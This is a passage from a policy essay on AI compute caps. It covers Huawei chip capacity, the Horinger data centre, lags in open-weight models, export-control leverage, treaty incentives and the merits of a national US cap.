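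Cost also matters, as the worked market showed. If Huawei's newest chip sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a dollar buys less than a third as much processing from Huawei as from Nvidia, but the same memory speed. Huawei may therefore be an expensive substitute for training but a competitive one for generating text. Few foreign buyers can test this yet. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has put off selling AI chips abroad.

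In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does for other large sites, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably contains. The buildings in operation hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

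Horinger has much less computing power than Colossus 2, but enough to defeat a cap. At half their rated speed, its 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in two weeks and reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under four hours. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the real times would probably be longer. Even at a tenth of that speed, though, reaching the treaty limit would take less than two days. Export controls can therefore keep China's total compute far below America's without preventing a run large enough to violate a safety cap.

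### Models that nobody can recall

A training cap can no longer restrict an open-weight model once its developer publishes it. Other people can copy the model at almost no cost, and no later law can recall every copy. The Diffusion Rule restricted the transfer of some closed models but not the publication of open ones.

Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI first found an average lag of three months on its index of general ability. Its later figure, for the period since January 2026, is four months. In October 2026, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

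The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also mentions a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, and links it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Even with the longer lags, a restriction on access works only for a short time. If the lag of six to seven months applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026, an open model would have matched its hacking skill by October or November. Open models can already be dangerous when used for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the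 updates.

Half a year can still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws the closed model finds. A limit on chips or running capacity also still has some effect after a model is published, because anyone who downloads a large model needs hardware to run it. Under such a cap, a small group could still run one copy but might be unable to run a thousand at once.

### Bringing outsiders under the cap

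A country that controls a scarce input can attach conditions to it. The November rule makes foreign data centres accept American limits in return for American chips, whether or not their governments agree. The G7 tried the same with insurance for Russian oil, but Russia found other ships. For now, Nvidia's chips are much harder to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. So for the next few years, American export decisions may affect China's supply more than Huawei's factories do.

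Supply conditions may become weaker the more governments use them. Tan reports the argument that Washington can cut off cloud access only once, and that doing so would push China to replace American technology faster. Checking customers also costs data centres money, which may lead some to prefer Chinese chips when they can get them. BIS already struggles to check hardware exports, so cloud companies would have to do most of the vetting.

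A treaty with inspections avoids that race between control and substitution if the main suppliers join. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity of all kinds at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, more than 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and 2 in Latin America. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 72 percent of the total. But each government would gain most if the other complied and it did not, and either could sign without enforcing the agreement, as Constantius apparently did when he put his name to the Edict but did little to apply it in Gaul and Britain.

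Smaller countries are a different problem, because the reward for staying out grows as others join. Suppose a cap drives away computing business worth 600 a year, and the countries outside share it equally. With six outsiders, each earns 100. If members receive benefits worth 250 a year, such as cheaper chips or access to the best models, countries gain by joining until only two are left outside. Those two earn 300 each, so they would lose by joining.

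A penalty can persuade outsiders to join. If members impose trade restrictions that cost each outsider 400 a year, the last two would each lose 100 by staying out. Even a single holdout would keep only 200 of its 600, less than the 250 it would get by joining. The Montreal Protocol used both penalties and payments. Its members banned trade in the controlled gases with countries that stayed outside, and a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching to other gases.

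The Diffusion Rule also offered a benefit, since a government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement. This would have helped a country that wanted 80,000 chips but not one that wanted 10,000. Members would have to offer countries that want few chips something else, such as a say in how the cap works.

Penalties work best against countries that need the treaty's members more than the members need them, and China isn't such a country. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response to American tariffs. The two sides then agreed to a one-year truce. Tan adds that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. Penalties might persuade Malaysia or Norway to join a treaty, but China would probably join only if it wanted the treaty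 for its own safety.

### Whether a national cap is worth having alone

The case for acting alone is strongest in the United States, which has about half of the world's data-centre capacity. American companies also own most of the world's AI compute, so a law that covered their foreign sites would reach much further than one limited to domestic sites. Rivals would need months to match the leading models and, with less compute, might take much longer to surpass them. The government could use that time for safety research or negotiation. It could also show that inspections work without ruining the industry, which would make it easier to ask other countries to accept them.

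Critics fear that the same work would continue abroad under less careful people. Developers could move staff and training runs to countries without a cap, where the American government could no longer monitor them. Tan makes the related point that Chinese customers' use of American cloud services may let intelligence agencies follow their progress.

A domestic cap on compute use would also leave more chips for other buyers. If American companies had to buy a tenth less of what Nvidia makes this year, 2.3 million H100-equivalents would be available to others, more than two and a half times Huawei's output. A national cap could therefore speed up foreign development unless the government also restricted exports or chip production.

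Supporters of a national cap need to show that the delay would be long enough to do something useful. The current lags in open models are an uncertain guide to its length, because followers can now study the leaders' products and train on their answers, and might slow down once the leaders stopped. If followers kept their present pace, the delay would be three to ten months, which is too short to negotiate most treaties. Supporters who expect other governments to copy the cap should also name those governments and say what they are waiting for.

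Opponents of a cap need evidence that a large share of the forbidden work would resume abroad and be at least as dangerous there as at home, not just that compute is available there. China rents a million H100-equivalents abroad, which proves that buyers will go to other countries for compute. But nobody knows how much compute China would have used without the controls, so the share that leaked is unknown.

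The November rule may provide better evidence. Existing data centres will need licences from February 2027. If Chinese customers then lose their rented capacity and Huawei can't replace it, supporters will have a measured example of a control that worked abroad. If Chinese companies soon have as much compute as before, opponents will be able to trace where the replacement capacity came from and estimate the leakage.
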